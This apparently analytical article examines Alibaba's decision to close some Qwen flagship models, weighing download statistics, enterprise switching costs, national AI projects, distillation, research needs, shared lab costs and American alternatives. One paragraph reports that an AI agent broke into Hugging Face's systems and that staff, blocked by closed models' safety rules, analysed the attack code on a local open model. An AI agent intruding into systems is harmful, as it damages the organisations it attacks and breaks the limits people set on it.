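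Alibaba's own figures are higher, but news reports disagree about the period they cover. In August the company announced more than 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that Qwen had reached this total in the past six months. China Daily and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) described it as a cumulative total across all platforms.

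The 3 billion figure is almost certainly cumulative. The Qwen team had claimed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January, according to *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding the 2.045 billion from January to July gives about 2.75 billion, and ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, could easily account for the rest. If the 3 billion covered only six months, other platforms would have had to provide at least 955 million downloads in that time.

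Alibaba's count and Hugging Face's should differ, because Hugging Face's covers seven months on one site and Alibaba's covers several years on all sites. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* correctly noted that the counts came from different sources, but treated the gap between them as an exaggeration.

The same article questioned Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 derivatives, twice what Hugging Face had counted. A looser definition could explain most of the difference. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen label. Applying the same ratio to its August count would give about 268,000, excluding any derivatives on ModelScope.

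### Why the totals would hide a loss

Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters have received 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion have received 1%, according to the summer study, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. None of the 25 models downloaded most in 2026 came out that year, and 13 date from 2022.

One of the older models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts text into a short list of numbers that a search engine can use to compare it with other texts. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 300,000 times for every "like" on the site, compared with about 60 downloads per like for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Existing software continues to download the older models even as developers talk about the new flagships.

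A flagship therefore makes almost no difference to Qwen's total. By 23 May, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Alibaba's open flagship from February, had 3.8 million downloads, while Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that can read images, had 206.8 million. The flagship's total was less than 0.2% of the downloads the whole family received from January to July. If Alibaba had published Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in April and each had been downloaded as often as the February flagship, the seven-month total would have been about 0.4% higher.

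The steady growth after April shows that Alibaba kept offering the kinds of model that account for most downloads, not that closing the flagships was harmless.

Download counts can be slow to reflect a fall in use, as they were for Meta's Llama family. Llama had 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but after Meta released a disappointing new version that spring, it fell out of the monthly top ten by August. Its cumulative downloads still rose from 324 million in September to 476 million the following March, presumably because many programs were still using older versions. Qwen's downloads could likewise keep growing for a long time even if developers had stopped choosing it for new work.

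Lambert and Brand devised a fairer test for large models, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

score = the model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score of 1 means that a model has matched the tenth-ranked one. The February flagship scored 10.7 after 14 days, 10.1 after 30 and 5.9 after 90. The related model with 122 billion parameters scored 6.7 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. People who run large models clearly wanted both Qwen models, but Alibaba published no successor to either in April.

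OpenRouter's rankings give only a hint of what happened next. Qwen3.6-Plus topped the daily ranking in early April. By the summer, the six most popular models there all came from Chinese companies, and *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* lists their developers as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba. Alibaba's closed models may have been more expensive or worse than the newest alternatives. Customers may also have moved to Alibaba's own subscriptions, which OpenRouter doesn't track.

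Alibaba can arguably close the top of its range without losing developers. Analysts at theCUBE Research think a family with many sizes is more likely to become a standard than one with only huge models, because developers can start with a small local model and later move to a large hosted one in the same family. They can still do this with Max closed, but only through Alibaba or one of its resellers.

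### Companies that run their own models

A company already using the February flagship could keep it after April but couldn't install the next version. It could switch to the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B or to a large model from another lab, such as Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4. To switch, the company has to repeat any fine-tuning, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and test everything again, and the new model may not fit on the same machines.

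This group is probably large. The American host Fireworks said in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. Lambert reported that this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer. Each of those models might account for a single download, or none that anyone could trace. Fireworks didn't say how many of these models started from Qwen.

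Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the main reason to avoid closed models is control, because a technology company won't want to hand its core abilities to a "black-box" API. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his business depends on people sharing models, but a recent attack on his company supports it. According to The AI Wire, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff tried to analyse the captured code with the best closed models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests. They completed the analysis with a compressed copy of the open GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

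Many other companies have less to lose from the closures. Lambert argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that anyone who uses AI with little modification will almost always pay more for an open model than for a closed one, because a large provider spreads its costs over many customers. Closing a flagship does little harm to a business that would have used it through a paid service anyway, provided the business can accept the provider's price and rules.

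### National projects

Governments and public institutions often adapt an open model because training one from scratch costs too much. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Qwen for Southeast Asian languages in SEA-LION. According to Hugging Face's spring report, open models appeal to governments because they can train them further on local data, under their own laws, and run them on machines in their own country.

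The immediate loss depended on the size of model a project needed. Teams working with about 30 billion parameters got two better Qwen models in April. But teams that wanted to adapt the strongest Qwen available had to stay with February's model until August, when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, which is six times as large.

The longer-term worry is that someone else can switch off access to a hosted model. Rai noted that people outside the United States briefly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 because of American export controls. A foreign ministry that rents Qwen4-Max from Alibaba runs a similar risk with Beijing. The Chinese government's October draft does not restrict hosted access, but officials could change that. If the ministry had downloaded a model's weights instead, officials could not take them back.

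Some countries are trying to avoid the dependence altogether by building their own models. South Korea has chosen five groups, including LG and Naver, to produce competitive domestic models. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Few countries have the money or computers to copy these projects.

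### Labs that learn from other models

Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, also works better with open weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. Someone who runs the large model can record all those probabilities. If "car" and "vehicle" have almost equal probabilities, the small model can learn that either word fits. An API usually returns only the chosen token, perhaps with the probabilities of a few others. The provider may also forbid customers from training competing models on the output.

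Qwen models have often been the students in this arrangement. DeepSeek trained an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on output from its large R1 model, and the resulting model had been downloaded 24.7 million times by May, almost exactly as often as R1. Alibaba still publishes models that make good students. Closing its flagships removed a possible teacher, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still offer others. Small labs would have a much harder time if all three stopped too.

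### Researchers

Academic AI research depends heavily on open models. At the most recent NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's report on Hugging Face's autumn study. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given at Harvard in October, includes Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in a short list of the open-weight models that researchers have used most.

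April's closures did not affect most research on what happens inside models. This research can't be done through an API, but few universities have a machine that can hold a model as large as February's flagship, so most of it already used smaller models.

The closures made it harder to test whether a behaviour grows stronger as models get larger. Researchers need models of several sizes that the same team trained in much the same way. Qwen3.5 came in a wide range of sizes, but the two open Qwen3.6 models were almost the same size. Researchers could add Kimi or DeepSeek as larger models, but then any difference might come from the training data or methods instead of the size.

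Open models are spreading quickly outside computer science but are still weak there. Between January and 20 November, people uploaded 14,800 scientific models to Hugging Face, up from 6,200 in the same period of 2025. But most of the open models tested on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

### The cost of research

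Lambert thinks the closures could also hurt the labs themselves. Most of the computing behind a leading model goes into experiments rather than the final training run. Lambert estimates the share at about 80%, with a wide margin of error, based on a study by the research institute Ai2 of its own model Olmo 3 and a study by Epoch AI of several leading labs. Labs try many designs, data mixtures and training methods, and most of them fail.

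A lab can skip some experiments if another lab has already published a detailed account of what worked. Lambert argues that Chinese labs help one another this way, through unusually thorough technical reports and deliberate sharing, and that this could let them keep going for longer than outsiders expect.

A simple example with invented figures illustrates the effect of withdrawal. Suppose each of five labs would spend 100 units on a new model if it worked alone, with 80 going to experiments and 20 to the final run. Each lab that publishes its findings saves every other lab 10 units.

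| Labs that publish | Cost to each publishing lab | Cost to each closed lab | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | No closed labs | 300 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 340 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 380 |
| 0 | No publishing labs | 100 | 500 |

The first lab to stop publishing still pays 60, because it can still read the others' work, while each of the other four now pays 70. The lab that closed pays more only if the others respond by closing too, and if they all do, each lab pays 100. Alibaba would therefore have little reason to consider the other labs' added costs when it decides whether to publish, although smaller labs with less money would feel them.

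The savings are uneven. Lambert thinks the leading American companies gain less from Chinese openness than Chinese labs do, because a lab that is ahead of the others learns less from them. Lambert also complains that companies often develop private versions of shared tools, so the public ones fall behind. For example, there is still no fully open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

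The argument is also about sharing knowledge, which isn't quite the same as publishing weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed but released a technical report on it. It also kept Qwen4-Max closed, but had already released the weights of a smaller model with an early version of the same design. It disclosed neither the size nor the design of Qwen3.7-Max, so other labs could learn very little from it. Unlike a report, published weights let other labs test a model themselves instead of trusting its developer's account.

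By this standard, Alibaba has only partly withdrawn. The damage so far is probably modest, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have kept publishing. Lambert has suggested that several companies may eventually have to fund a shared open model, because no single company will be able to afford to keep giving away frontier models.

### American replacements

Anyone who wants an alternative to Qwen can also choose from more American models than at the start of the year.

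| Model | Developer | Parameters | Closest open Qwen model in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 952 billion | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, February |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 561 billion | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, February |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | About 120 billion | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, February |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | About 30 billion | Qwen3.8-27B, August |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | About 30 billion | Qwen3.8-27B, August |

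The first two are useful to people with large servers, because since February Alibaba has published no model sized between Qwen3.8-Flash and the very large Qwen3.8-Max. At the next size down, American models were already more popular than Qwen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 on Lambert and Brand's metric after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, also about 120 billion parameters, scored 11.0 after 60 days, compared with 6.7 for the Qwen model.

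Nvidia may be the most dependable of these companies. It sells chips, so it earns money when anyone runs an open model on them, in any cloud. It also publishes much of its training data. On 11 August it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning alongside a free program that sends each task to the model that suits it best, which encourages companies to use several models.

Meta had released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 the day before. A compressed version is less than 20 gigabytes, so it can run on a good home computer. Meta put stricter terms on another model, Muse Spark Open. Like Moonshot's licence for K3, its licence requires hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement. Google had already moved to looser terms by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

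Licence terms vary more among American models than Chinese ones. Among the models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face examined for its summer report, 81% of the Chinese ones had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones. Another 41% of the American models had custom terms, and 30% declared no licence, so a company's lawyers have no terms to approve.

These models are not yet as popular as Qwen's. By the end of November, more than three months after their release, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size, had reached 2.1 million in its first two weeks, though that figure combines several versions of the files. But interest is growing. Inkling-2-Mini, a newer model from Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record for a Western model.

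The American supply of open models also depends partly on Chinese models. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released from January to July were adaptations of Chinese models, such as compressed copies or versions for a particular chip. AMD uploaded many of these but no large model of its own. If Chinese labs stopped releasing open models, new American releases of that size would come mainly from the few companies that train their own, such as Nvidia, Thinking Machines and the start-up Arcee AI.
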